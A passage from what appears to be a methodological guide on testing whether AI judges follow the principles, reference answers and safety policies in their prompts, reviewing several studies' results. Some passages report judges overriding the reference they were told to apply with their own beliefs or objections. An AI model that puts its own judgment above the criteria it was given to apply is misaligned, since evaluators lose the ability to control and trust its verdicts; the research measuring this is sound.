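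A researcher can estimate r from either test by also running the same judge without the principle, but there may be few divergent pairs. A judge with a default accuracy of 89.5% would have about 51 divergent pairs on PrincipleBench, or about seven per principle, which is too few to estimate r for any one principle.

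## Building cases where principle and default disagree

An ordinary test set may contain too few divergent cases to estimate r. If r is near 50%, 50 divergent cases give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and 200 give about 7. At a divergence rate of 5%, a researcher would have to label 4,000 pairs to find those 200. Researchers can instead construct divergent cases by changing the responses or the principle.

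| Method | What the researcher does | Strength | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Keeps the ordinary pairs on which the judge's default conflicts with the principle | The cases resemble those the judge will meet in use | The set also collects noise and cases that are too hard for the judge |
| Writing pairs | Writes two responses so that the principle requires the one the judge likes less | Supplies as many cases as needed on the exact point in question | The required response is worse in other ways, or the principle doesn't decide the pair |
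| Reversing the principle | Keeps the pairs and replaces the principle with its opposite | Every pair the principle decides is divergent under one of the two versions | The reversed principle is one that nobody would use |
| Arbitrary principles | Invents a principle on which the judge has no view | No strong default stands in the way | The result is too optimistic about principles the judge resists |

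### Mining ordinary pairs

Mining needs only the records from the previous section, which show what people say N requires on each pair and what the judge chooses by default. The researcher keeps the pairs on which the two differ and runs the judge on them with N in the prompt. The resulting r is measured on the kind of case the judge will actually meet, which none of the other methods can guarantee.

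As with the close calls described earlier, selecting cases on a single noisy run makes r look too high. Suppose 1,000 pairs include 40 on which the judge reliably prefers the wrong response and 100 on which it chooses at random. One run without N will put all 40 in the divergent set, along with about 50 of the random ones. Even if N has no effect, the judge will choose the required response by chance on about 25 of those 50 pairs in a run with N, and r will seem to be 25 ÷ 90, or 28%.

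The remedy is to run the judge again *without* N on the selected pairs. Any pair that now moves to the required side does so without help from the principle. In this example about 28% would move, which accounts for the whole effect. The nine-out-of-ten check removes most of these pairs before the test starts.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used a strict filter of this kind. To study how language models behave when a prompt contradicts what they learned in training, they first had to establish what each model believed. For each question, they asked the model about two contradictory answers in several wordings, and kept the question only if the model always accepted the same answer and rejected the other. A single yes-or-no question would have been unreliable, because models tend to agree with whatever answer the prompt proposes.

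Of roughly 13,700 questions, the filter kept 7,250 for GPT-5.2 but only 177 for OLMo2-7B. A filter this strict also keeps the cases where the default is strongest, and the judge may well follow a principle more readily on the excluded cases. The researcher should therefore report how many pairs the filter excluded.

Mined cases can also be divergent only because they are hard. A judge's default will conflict with F, the principle about factual errors, mostly where the errors are subtle. Adding F probably won't help the judge notice them, so r will be low even if the judge is trying to apply the principle. *RubricEval* (2026), a test of how well AI judges check individual requirements, found that some kinds are much harder to check than others. All the judges struggled to verify formatting and to decide whether a response had kept to an assigned role. GPT-4o was right on only 67.0% of requirements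 about form and 61.3% of those about the order of items. A principle about order could therefore look neglected only because order is hard to check.

### Writing pairs against the default

A researcher who writes the responses can keep the difficulty low. The aim is a pair in which a person sees at once which response the principle requires, while the judge prefers the other. This is such a pair for N, "choose the response that gives the facts and leaves the decision to the user":

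| | Text |
|---|---|
| The user's question | "My landlord is offering a one-year lease at $1,450 a month or a two-year lease at $1,500. Which should I sign?" |
| Response A | "The two-year lease costs $36,000 in total. The one-year lease costs $17,400, and you don't yet know the rent for the second year. The totals are equal if that rent is $1,550 a month, a rise of about 7%. Leaving a two-year lease early may cost you a fee. The choice depends on how sure you are of staying and how much you value a fixed rent." |
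| Response B | "The two-year lease costs $36,000 in total. The one-year lease costs $17,400, and you don't yet know the rent for the second year. The totals are equal if that rent is $1,550 a month, a rise of about 7%. Leaving a two-year lease early may cost you a fee. Sign the two-year lease. You will know your rent for both years and won't have to negotiate next year." |

N requires A, but a judge that favours direct answers will probably choose B, as in the student loan example. The researcher still has to record the judge's default verdict, because even a carefully written pair isn't divergent for a judge that chooses A by default.

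The two responses share their first four sentences and have nearly the same length. This matters because N requires both giving the facts and leaving the decision to the user. Suppose A left the decision to the user but gave no figures, while B gave the figures and a recommendation. Each response would meet one requirement, and N doesn't rank the two requirements, so the pair would have no required verdict and could not be a divergent case.

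Judges often choose a winner even when the rubric doesn't determine one. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested six open-weight judges, run without a reasoning step, on rubrics that listed several criteria but did not say how to resolve conflicts between them. The judges were correct when one response was at least as good on every criterion. On 1,345 conflicts, they picked a winner that the rubric didn't support between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the judge. In 577 cases, a judge made the same unsupported choice in both presentation orders, and it always chose the response that met more criteria, although the test had banned deciding by that count. A researcher who had labelled those pairs by counting criteria would have concluded that the judges were following the rubric.

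It is better to vary the strength of the default by changing how persuasive B is than by making A, the required response, worse. The researcher could write one version in which B's recommendation is brief and another in which B also explains it persuasively, then report r for each. If A were clumsy and incomplete, nearly every judge would choose B by default, but r would then measure how much bad writing the judge will overlook for the sake of N. The people labelling the pair might also hesitate.

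If a language model writes the pairs, it should write both responses. Judges may favour text from particular models, so if a person wrote one response and a model edited the other, the verdict could depend on that preference as well as on the difference being tested.

Written pairs provide little evidence of how common divergence is, so δ has to be measured on ordinary cases. Even if r is 60% on written pairs and δ is 5% on ordinary pairs, N may not change 3% of ordinary verdicts, because the ordinary divergent cases may be harder or the defaults on them stronger.

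### Reversing the principle on fixed pairs

The researcher can also leave the responses alone and reverse the principle. The opposite of N, N′, is "choose the response that gives the facts and tells the user what to do". On the lease pair, N requires A and N′ requires B. Any default verdict conflicts with one of them, so a judge that ignores its instructions can't satisfy both.

Suppose δ is the divergence rate under N, as before. On that share of the pairs the default conflicts with N, and on the rest it conflicts with N′. Let r′ be the judge's responsiveness to N′ on the pairs where N′ is divergent. Under the same three assumptions as the basic formula, the share of verdicts that differ between N and N′ is:

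δ × r + (1 − δ) × r′

The share of verdicts that change after the reversal is an average of the two responsiveness rates. A low share can't come from redundancy, because the judge's default disagrees with one version of the principle on every pair. In the earlier table, the invented judges A, B and C had flip rates of 4%, 4% and 0% when the researcher added a principle. If each responded to the reversed principle as it did to the original, A would change 80% of its verdicts after the reversal, B would change 10% and C would change none.

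The researcher doesn't need to record the default for this calculation, but does need pairs where N favors one response. N′ must also be the true opposite of N. "Don't choose the response that gives the facts and leaves the decision to the user" would be a poor N′, because a response could comply by leaving out the facts. Bagaria and colleagues, who reversed health rubrics while keeping the responses fixed, had a small language model write the reversals and then checked them by hand.

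### Ordinary, flipped and neutral labels

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of the difference a reversal makes. Its method runs Constitutional AI backwards, starting from pairs that already have a preferred response. A language model proposes short principles that might explain each preference. The method then merges similar principles, tests which ones help a judge reproduce the preferences, and keeps about five. The researchers gave these principles to a judge and counted how often it agreed with the original labels.

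The researchers used two sources of pairs. One was AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each with preferences from four people. The researchers took the majority preference as the label, then made a second version with every label flipped. In the main experiment, they used 65 pairs to produce the principles and another 65 to test them.

The other source was a set of invented pairs, 30 for each of three sets of labels. The ordinary labels favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the flipped labels favoured false, useless and rude ones. The neutral labels favoured cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The table shows agreement with the labels, averaged over six repetitions.

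| Pairs and labels | Judge | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, ordinary | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92% |
| Invented, flipped | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84% |
| Invented, neutral | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38% | 87% |
| AlpacaEval, ordinary | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, ordinary | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65% | 67% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36% | 39% |
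| AlpacaEval, flipped, 324 test pairs | GPT-4o | 34% | 61% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped, 324 test pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 46% | 54% |

On the ordinary AlpacaEval labels, the principles made little difference to either judge. GPT-4o's agreement even fell slightly, perhaps because a short list of principles captures less than the judge's own sense of quality. These results alone don't show whether the judges were ignoring the principles. With flipped labels, GPT-4o's agreement rose by 39 points in the smaller run, so it could act on principles that opposed its default. GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreement barely changed, and even in the larger run it ended close to the 50% expected from random choice.

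We can turn the larger run into an estimate of responsiveness. Without principles GPT-4o agreed with 34% of the flipped labels, so the other 66% of pairs were divergent. The principles raised agreement to 61%:

(61 − 34) ÷ 66 ≈ 41%

This is *net* responsiveness, the gain in agreement divided by δ, which is only a lower bound on r.

The 41% is hard to interpret, however, because the judge's prompt told it to choose at random when none of the rules applied. A judge that chose at random on every pair would agree with half the labels and show a net responsiveness of (50 − 34) ÷ 66, or 24%, without following any principle. One that reversed its default on every pair would reach 66% agreement and show 48%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that something like this happens, because a few principles that oppose a model's habits may lead it to act out an opposite character even on pairs the principles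 don't cover.

Adding a judge's agreement with the ordinary labels to its agreement with the flipped ones corrects for the random choices. A judge that ignores the principles scores 100 points in total, as does one that always chooses at random. In the smaller run, GPT-4o with principles scored 68.5 + 66.4, 35 points above that baseline, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 67.4 + 39.5, only 7 above. The conclusion about the two judges therefore still holds, though the size of the effect remains uncertain.

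Two features of the set-up add to that uncertainty. First, the required verdicts were 65 flipped human preferences, which five principles can only approximate. When the researchers chose the principles at random from the candidates instead of testing them first, GPT-4o's agreement with the flipped labels fell from 66% to 41%, so some of the shortfall in the main result may also come from the principles and not the judge. Second, the prompts differed in more than the principles. Without principles, GPT-4o had to rank the responses for a leaderboard of AI models, and with them it only had to select one output.

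GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 84% on flipped labels for the invented pairs, though it failed on AlpacaEval. The two responses in each invented pair differed in one obvious way, whereas responses in ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once. The researchers also tested the judge on the same 30 pairs that had produced the principles. Following reversed principles on the invented pairs is therefore weak evidence that the judge would follow them on ordinary pairs.

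All of these judges are old models. The researchers also gave the best flipped constitution to two Claude 3 models, which were current in 2024. Agreement rose from 24% to 59% for Claude 3 Opus and from 37% to 60% for Claude 3 Haiku. It rose more, from 26% to 70%, for GPT-4o, which had written the principles.

### Principles on which the judge has no view

The neutral labels are an example of the fourth method. A judge presumably has no default preference between a story about a cat and one about a dog, so a principle favoring cat stories has little to override. To build such a test, the researcher chooses an arbitrary feature, writes pairs in which only one response has it, and asks the judge to prefer that response. If the verdicts still don't change, strong defaults are an unlikely explanation.

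A judge with no view on a principle can still have a default verdict on each pair. Without principles, GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with the neutral labels on 33% to 40% of the pairs in all six repetitions, whereas a judge choosing at random would have varied more and averaged about 50%. The two responses in a pair may have differed in other ways that affected the judge's verdicts, or it may have slightly preferred blue. The researcher therefore has to record the default for neutral principles too, and will usually find that about half the pairs are divergent by chance.

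On the neutral pairs, net responsiveness was (87 − 38) ÷ 62, or 79%. This shows how responsive the judge is when little opposes the principle. It would be a poor prediction for N, because training that rewarded direct answers would push the judge against N but not against the principle about cats.

### Swapping the reference answer

More recent evidence comes from judges that grade answers to factual questions. The judge receives a question, a *reference answer* to treat as correct, and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate matches the reference. The reference works like a principle because it determines which verdict the judge should give. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference with a wrong answer and kept the candidates the same.

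They built their cases in four steps:

1. They took questions and reference answers from four public datasets, about 1,000 from each of three and 452 from the fourth.
2. They replaced each reference with a wrong answer. In a *random swap* this was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as a different person's name. In a *plausible swap* it was a believable mistake written by GPT-5.
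3. They asked all thirteen judges whether the new answer was correct and discarded any that even one judge accepted.
4. GPT-4o wrote two candidates for each question, one that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the swapped reference.

Each judge graded both candidates under both references. Under the swapped reference, the candidate that repeated the wrong answer counted as correct and the one with the true answer counted as incorrect. People checked the swaps and the candidates by hand.

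The results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions, show how much judges differ:

| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o followed the swapped reference in 49.8% of cases overall, rejecting 85.5% of the true answers, as the reference required, but accepting only 14.0% of the wrong answers that matched the reference. It seems to have accepted only answers that agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge. A judge that marked everything "incorrect" would also have scored 50%. Llama-3.3-70B mostly kept to its own knowledge on both kinds of case, following the reference 42.1% and 30.3% of the time. A single r can therefore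 hide a large difference between the two kinds of case, so a researcher should calculate r separately for each verdict that the principle can require.

Comparing a candidate with a reference is the same task whichever reference is in the prompt, and GPT-4o did it almost perfectly with the original references. The drop in accuracy with swapped references must therefore come largely from the conflict, not from the cases being harder. The drop was smaller when the swapped reference was plausible, with GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ falling only to 77.1%. It was larger for famous names than for obscure ones, and larger for stable facts than for quickly changing ones, as we would expect if more firmly held defaults are harder to override.

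Lee and colleagues also ran a control in which the reference agreed with the judge. They found questions in NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, on which the judge's answer differed from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. The gap in accuracy nearly disappeared. The researchers conclude that judges can carry out the procedure and fail only when the reference contradicts what they believe. The control is not conclusive, though, because the original reference contradicted the judge on those questions and accuracy with it was just as high. The judge's beliefs may have been weak on these questions, which would make either reference easy to accept.

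Changing the instructions helped GPT-4o only a little. Explicitly telling it to ignore outside knowledge narrowed its gap on SciQ's random swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason first widened the gap to 66.2. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the swapped reference and the candidate answered Bing Russell. The judge reasoned that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the candidate incorrect. With plausible swaps, reasoning narrowed the gap slightly, and the Qwen model trained to reason did far better than the version that wasn't.

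### Why GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gave different results

Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 still had trouble with this, although GPT-5, an earlier model, adhered almost perfectly. They gave GPT-5.2 passages that either supported or contradicted its beliefs and told it to answer multiple-choice questions using only the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its beliefs than when the passage agreed with them. The gap was larger for two older, smaller models, at about 36 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 46 for Qwen2.5-14B.

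GPT-5 had to check whether one short answer matched another, while GPT-5.2 had to read a passage, write an explanation and choose among four options, one of which was the answer it already believed. Sun and colleagues found that conflict made little difference when a model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. Comparing a candidate answer with a reference is closer to copying than to answering a question about a passage, so a small gap for GPT-5 is compatible with a large one for GPT-5.2.

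The implausible passages may also have been harder to use. A language model rewrote real passages to contradict common knowledge or logic, so some of the 31 points could reflect confusing text rather than GPT-5.2's tendency to override it. Although GPT-5.2 followed the passage too little in this task, it relied on the passage too much in another. When told to *ignore* the passage and answer from its own knowledge, it was right 89.2% of the time with a supporting passage but only 33.7% with a plausible contradicting one.

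Sun and colleagues tested only GPT-4o as a judge, on 50 examples. Its Cohen's kappa with human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the human graders themselves (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In one example, the expected answer was that people can treat a toothache at home. The graded response said so but also repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. The researchers infer that stronger models may be no better as judges. That is possible, but the GPT-5.2 result doesn't show it.

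Where the studies overlap, they agree that GPT-4o lets its own knowledge override the text it should grade against. It is unclear whether a newer judge treats a principle like N as a reference to match or a passage to interpret. Deciding whether a response "leaves the decision to the user" takes more interpretation than comparing two names, so the results for GPT-5 may be too optimistic for N. The researcher would have to test the judge on N itself.

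### Principles the judge objects to

Reversing a principle can produce one that no developer would write. The flipped constitution that worked best on AlpacaEval included "Select the response that contains incorrect or nonsensical logic". Another, for the invented pairs, favoured a negative or dismissive tone and inaccurate information. Training teaches judges not to favour such responses, so a judge might refuse these principles and still follow N whenever N conflicts with its default. A low r on objectionable principles is therefore weak evidence about how the judge treats ordinary ones.

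The reverse inference is safer. A judge that follows a principle calling for nonsensical logic has probably learned to put written instructions above its own preferences, and will probably follow milder principles too. Even then, the researcher should check that the judge isn't just reversing every verdict.

Swapped references raise a similar difficulty, because a judge that refuses to accept a false statement as correct is doing something its developer might want in other settings. Lee and colleagues argue that this is still a failure, since the judge's job in a reference-based test is to apply the reference. Their argument is sound for such a test, but a principle such as N doesn't require the judge to accept anything false, so a judge may resist N less than it resists a swapped reference. The judge has no such reason to refuse when both responses in a pair are true, as in the lease example.

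One solution is to choose opposing principles that sensible people could disagree about. A developer might adopt either N or N′. The same is true of the strict and lenient policies that judges readily followed in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. Switching between those policies is a milder edit than a full reversal, since a lenient policy still treats some content as unsafe, but the results are more relevant to the edits developers make.

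If the only available reversal is objectionable, the researcher can give the judge a legitimate reason for it. Findeis and colleagues told the model that proposed the principles, but not the judge, that the selection was meant to find bad responses and keep them from users. Adding a similar sentence to the judge's prompt might reduce refusals. The prompt without the principle should include the sentence too, so that the researcher doesn't attribute its effect to the principle. The researcher should report r for these principles separately from r for those a developer might use.

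## Separating a response to meaning from a response to wording

Reversing a principle changes its words as well as its meaning. Suppose 20% of verdicts change when a researcher replaces N with its opposite, N′. Some may have changed because N′ requires the other response. Others may have changed because the judge reacts to almost any new text in its prompt, and a few because of jitter. The flip rate includes all three kinds of change.

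After any edit to a principle, a judge's verdicts may change because of the new meaning or the new wording, and the two causes are hardest to separate when the edit is small. Replacing "must" with "should" changes the required verdict on only a few cases, so a handful of flips could be correct or just a reaction to the new words.

### Four runs on each case

To separate the causes, the researcher runs the judge on every case with the original principle, with the same prompt again, with a paraphrase of the principle, and with a version that changes its meaning. The paraphrase requires the same verdict as the original on every case, and the changed version requires a different verdict on a known set of cases. The table shows invented results for 200 pairs on which N requires a definite choice.

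| Run | Principle in the prompt | Verdicts that differ from the first run |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repeat | "Choose the response that gives the facts and leaves the decision to the user." | 8 (4%) |
| Paraphrase | "Pick the answer that sets out the facts and lets the user make the decision." | 18 (9%) |
| Meaning change | "Choose the response that gives the facts and tells the user what to do." | 130 (65%) |

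Two subtractions then give the size of each response:

wording effect = paraphrase flip rate − repeat flip rate = 9% − 4% = 5 points

meaning effect = meaning-change flip rate − paraphrase flip rate = 65% − 9% = 56 points

The reversed principle also contains new words, so the researcher compares it with the paraphrase instead of the repeat. This comparison is fair only if the paraphrase changes at least as much of the text as the reversal does. The 56 points are an underestimate, because a random flip can cancel a flip caused by the meaning. The same correction for jitter gives 56 ÷ (100 − 2 × 9), or 68%.

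The researcher should also count the flips in each direction. Jitter moves about as many verdicts one way as the other, because two runs of an identical prompt are interchangeable. If 16 of the 18 paraphrase flips went to the response that gives a recommendation, the new wording would have pushed the judge towards it. That would mean either that the judge is sensitive to some phrase in the paraphrase, or that the paraphrase doesn't mean quite the same as N.

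Adding an exception to a principle can show whether the judge applies an edit only where it should. A reversal can't show this, because it changes the required verdict on every pair. Suppose the developer adds "unless the user asks for a recommendation" to N. The verdict should change on pairs where the user asks for one, as in the lease example, and stay the same on the rest. A judge that became more favourable to recommendations everywhere would fail on the pairs where the user doesn't ask for one.

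Detecting a small wording effect takes many cases. Weng, Feng and Xie calculate in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* that, with 5% jitter, a researcher needs about 185 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point wording effect, and about 477 for a 3-point effect.

### What each pattern of results implies

| Paraphrase compared with repeat | Meaning change compared with paraphrase | What it implies |
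|---|---|---|
| About as many flips | Many more flips, in the required direction | The judge responds to the principle's meaning and hardly at all to its wording |
| About as many flips | About as many flips | The judge doesn't respond to the principle, or a fault in the set-up hides its response |
| More flips | Many more flips, in the required direction | The judge responds to the meaning, but some verdicts depend on the phrasing |
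| More flips | About as many flips | The judge reacts to new text but not to what the text requires |
| More flips, nearly all in one direction | Any result | The paraphrase may not be equivalent, so the researcher should check it before going further |

Neither edit is enough on its own. Judge C from the earlier example ignores its principle, so it never changes a verdict after a paraphrase. A researcher who ran only the paraphrase would conclude that C is the most reliable judge available. If a researcher ran only the meaning change and 30% of verdicts changed, the judge would seem fairly responsive, but 28% might also have changed after a paraphrase.

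### Checking that a paraphrase is equivalent

If a supposed paraphrase changes the correct verdict on some cases, the researcher will count a judge's correct changes as sensitivity to wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report this error in an earlier, withdrawn version of *JudgeSense*, their benchmark of how often a judge changes its verdict when its instructions are reworded. One fact-checking instruction swapped the meanings of the two answers, which inflated the measured disagreement for every judge.

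In the rebuilt benchmark, a program confirms that the two instructions in each pair have the same set of answers with the same meanings, use vocabulary that belongs to the task, and aren't near-copies of each other. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the instructions call for the same judgment. No independent rater scored the 40 pairs for equivalence, so some of the reported wording effects may come from small differences in meaning.

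In Weng and colleagues' study, AI judges read a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then label the actions safe or unsafe. Three people compared each rewritten policy with the original on six dimensions and rated each dimension as preserved, weakened or broken. The last column below gives invented edits to one of the study's clauses, "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization."

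| Dimension | What has to stay the same | An edit that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Force | How binding the rule is | "must not" becomes "should avoid" |
| Scope | Which behaviour it covers | "private information" becomes "medical records" |
| Exceptions | When the rule doesn't apply | "or in an emergency" is added |
| Burden of proof | Who has to justify the action | The user has to show that authorization was missing |
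| Default | The verdict when the evidence is unclear | Unclear cases become safe |
| Threshold | How serious a breach has to be | Only sharing that causes significant harm counts |

The researchers certified a rewrite only if all three raters judged all six dimensions to be preserved. They collected the six ratings before asking for an overall opinion, so that the opinion couldn't influence the ratings. About 97% of the rewrites meant to be equivalent passed the first time, and the researchers regenerated the others until they passed. The raters found all six dimensions preserved in only 30% of the rewrites designed to change the meaning slightly, so they weren't simply approving everything.

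Even so, some of the study's examples of equivalent rewrites arguably change the meaning. One replaces "authorization" with "consent", though an employer can authorize the release of a customer's data without the customer's consent. Another moves the exception to the front and calls sharing with verified authorization "acceptable". The original clause forbids sharing without authorization but doesn't say that sharing with authorization is always acceptable, so a judge could reasonably read the rewrite as adding a permission.

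Comparing two policies in the abstract can miss such differences, so a researcher can also have one group of people label a sample of cases under the original wording and another group label the same sample under the paraphrase. If people disagree more between the groups than within them, the paraphrase has changed the required verdict on some cases.

### Equivalent rewrites and a change of threshold

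Weng and colleagues started from a policy that lists six kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as facilitating fraud or taking an important action that the user didn't verify. For each record, a language model that was not among the judges rewrote the policy in five ways. Three rewrites were meant to preserve the meaning:

- new sentence structure, such as passive for active
- synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not"
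- exceptions moved to the front.

The other two changed it slightly. One weakened "must not" to "should avoid", and the other described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour, which can alter the verdict the policy supports in borderline cases.

The judge also ran three times on the original policy, all at temperature 0. The researchers measured jitter as the share of these repeated runs that disagreed, and subtracted it:

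excess flip rate = flip rate after the rewrite − jitter

This is the wording effect defined above. GPT-5.4-mini judged 500 records, and most of the other models judged 200. Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, but the results cover only 245 because some of its answers were unreadable.

To test a larger change in meaning, the researchers compared a strict policy with a lenient one on 200 records. Both cover the same six kinds of behaviour. The strict policy uses phrases such as "must not" and "any", and tells the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient policy uses phrases such as "clearly and significantly" and tells the judge to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases.

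In the table, the five rewrite columns give excess flip rates, and the last column gives all flips, without subtracting jitter.

| Judge | Jitter | New structure | Synonyms | Exceptions first | "Should avoid" | Safe behaviour first | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 6.8% | 32.0% |
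| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | −2.5% | 3.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 6.1% | 9.7% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 59.0% |

Subtracting jitter changes which judge looks worst. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each equivalent rewrite, but it changed nearly as many when the prompt stayed the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever changed a verdict on an identical prompt, so nearly all of its flips came from the rewrites.

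The largest excess after an equivalent rewrite was 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash (the paper's abstract gives 9.1%, the figure for DeepSeek-V3.2). When the researchers later collected new data for a robustness check, Gemini's excess after a new sentence structure was only 2.1%, though they note that companies may have updated the models in the meantime. The effect of moving exceptions held up better. For DeepSeek, it was 9.5% in the new data, and it was still that judge's largest effect among the equivalent rewrites on another set of records (4.1%) and under a different base policy (7.2%).

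In one of DeepSeek's flips, an agent had republished public-health content, and people labelled the record safe. DeepSeek also called it safe in all three runs on the original policy and after the change of sentence structure. With the exceptions moved to the front, it called the record unsafe because the agent had republished copyrighted material without verified authorization. The policy's authorization rule concerned private data, so the rewrite seems to have drawn DeepSeek's attention to that rule in a case where it didn't apply.

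Results for one policy also don't transfer reliably to another. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest average excess of the four smaller judges under the main policy, 1.1%, and the largest under the other policy, 6.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average excess of 3.6% under the main policy and 0.5% under the other.

### Is the response to meaning and wording equally strong?

Weng and colleagues' results for the change from strict to lenient don't support their conclusion that the judges react to meaningful changes and meaningless rewrites "with comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart. After subtracting jitter, this change moved between 31% and 66% of the four smaller judges' verdicts. That is about three times the largest excess after any equivalent rewrite for Gemini, five times for Claude Haiku 4.5, seven times for DeepSeek and 20 times for GPT-5.4-mini. Across all five judges, 515 of the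 516 changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe, a pattern that jitter would not produce.

The claim fits the small changes in meaning better. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an excess of 4.9% after "should avoid" and 6.4% after an equivalent rewrite that moved the exceptions. Gemini's two small meaning changes gave 6.1% and 9.7%, within the range of its equivalent rewrites. But a judge that reads the policy correctly might produce the same results. It would change few verdicts, because most records would get the same verdict under "must not" and "should avoid". The raters had also found no change in meaning at all in 30% of these rewrites. A fair comparison of the two responses would have needed records on which the weaker wording required a different verdict.

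Another result gives more reason to doubt that the judges were applying the threshold. In the dataset used for the strict and lenient policies, people had already labelled each record under both a strict and a lenient standard. The two labels agreed on 150 of the 200 records. A judge that applied the lenient policy as those people applied their lenient standard would change its verdicts mostly on the other 50.

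| Judge | Changed where people's labels agreed (150 records) | Changed where people's labels differed (50 records) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 50.0% |

About seven in ten of the changed verdicts were on records where the human label had stayed the same. The judges may have become more lenient in general instead of deciding which records the new threshold affected. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the human labellers did not use the study's policies. Under the study's strict policy, the judge must call doubtful cases unsafe, which may have changed the required verdict on some of the 150 records.

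A consistent direction of change is also, by itself, weak evidence of understanding. When the researchers inserted irrelevant details into the policy, such as a version number and an evaluator's ID, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and 35 of the 43 changes went from safe to unsafe. The judges may have treated the official-looking text as a sign of strictness. The effect was much smaller than that of the lenient policy, but it shows that irrelevant text can shift verdicts mostly in one direction.

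### A frontier judge

GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to responding only to meaning. Equivalent rewrites changed no more of its verdicts than jitter did, with an average excess of −0.8%. The lenient policy changed 59% of its verdicts, and all 118 changes went from unsafe to safe. The study doesn't report how many of those changes were on records where the human labels agreed, so it is unclear whether this judge applied the threshold more selectively than the others.

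The negative excess may also make it look slightly better than it is. The researchers used the majority verdict from the three runs on the original policy as each record's reference, which is more stable than any single run. If a judge gives the same verdict on a record 90% of the time, whatever the wording, two of its runs would disagree 18% of the time, but a separate run would disagree with the majority of three only about 12% of the time. If the researchers counted flips against the majority, subtracting the 18% would give an excess of −6 points with no wording effect at all. This matters most for judges with high jitter, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4-mini.

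GPT-5.6 Sol is nevertheless rated "fragile", with a score of 0.54 out of 1. It lost points only because 31% of its changed verdicts occurred after an equivalent rewrite on a record where the human labels agreed. Jitter alone could produce this share. Three of the five rewrites were equivalent, and the human labels agreed on about two thirds of the records in this part of the test, so evenly spread jitter would put about 40% (3/5 × 2/3) of the flips in this category. The excess flip rate is a better guide because the share doesn't measure how many verdicts flipped.

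### Testing paraphrases and a reversal as one family

In *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, Uyar, an independent researcher, uses a stricter test, which requires the judge to be right on every version of a criterion. The manuscript covers only two small models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each *criterion family* keeps the question and the two candidate answers fixed and has four versions of the criterion: a base version, two paraphrases, and a reversal that makes the other candidate the correct choice.

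Uyar built two kinds of family. In the first, the criterion is an answer key for a factual question, and one candidate matches the key. The reversal replaces the key with the other candidate's answer. In the second, the candidates are short biographies of the same person that differ in one fact, such as the person's field of work. Both biographies are true, so a judge can't use its knowledge to decide between them. The base rubric gives more weight to one of the two facts, and the reversal gives more weight to the other.

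Each result below comes from 600 families. The last two columns include only families in which the judge was right on the base version.

| Families | Judge | Right on the base version | Right on all four versions | Right on the reversal | Right on both paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Answer key | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 100% |
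| Biographies | Qwen2.5-14B | 78.3% | 49.8% | 74.0% | 89.6% |
| Biographies | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 21.7% | 42.9% | 77.5% |

Both of Uyar's judges did almost perfectly with answer keys. Lee and colleagues found much larger failures when they replaced reference answers, but their judges had to accept or reject a single answer. Uyar's judges only had to say which of two candidates matched the key, which is probably easier.

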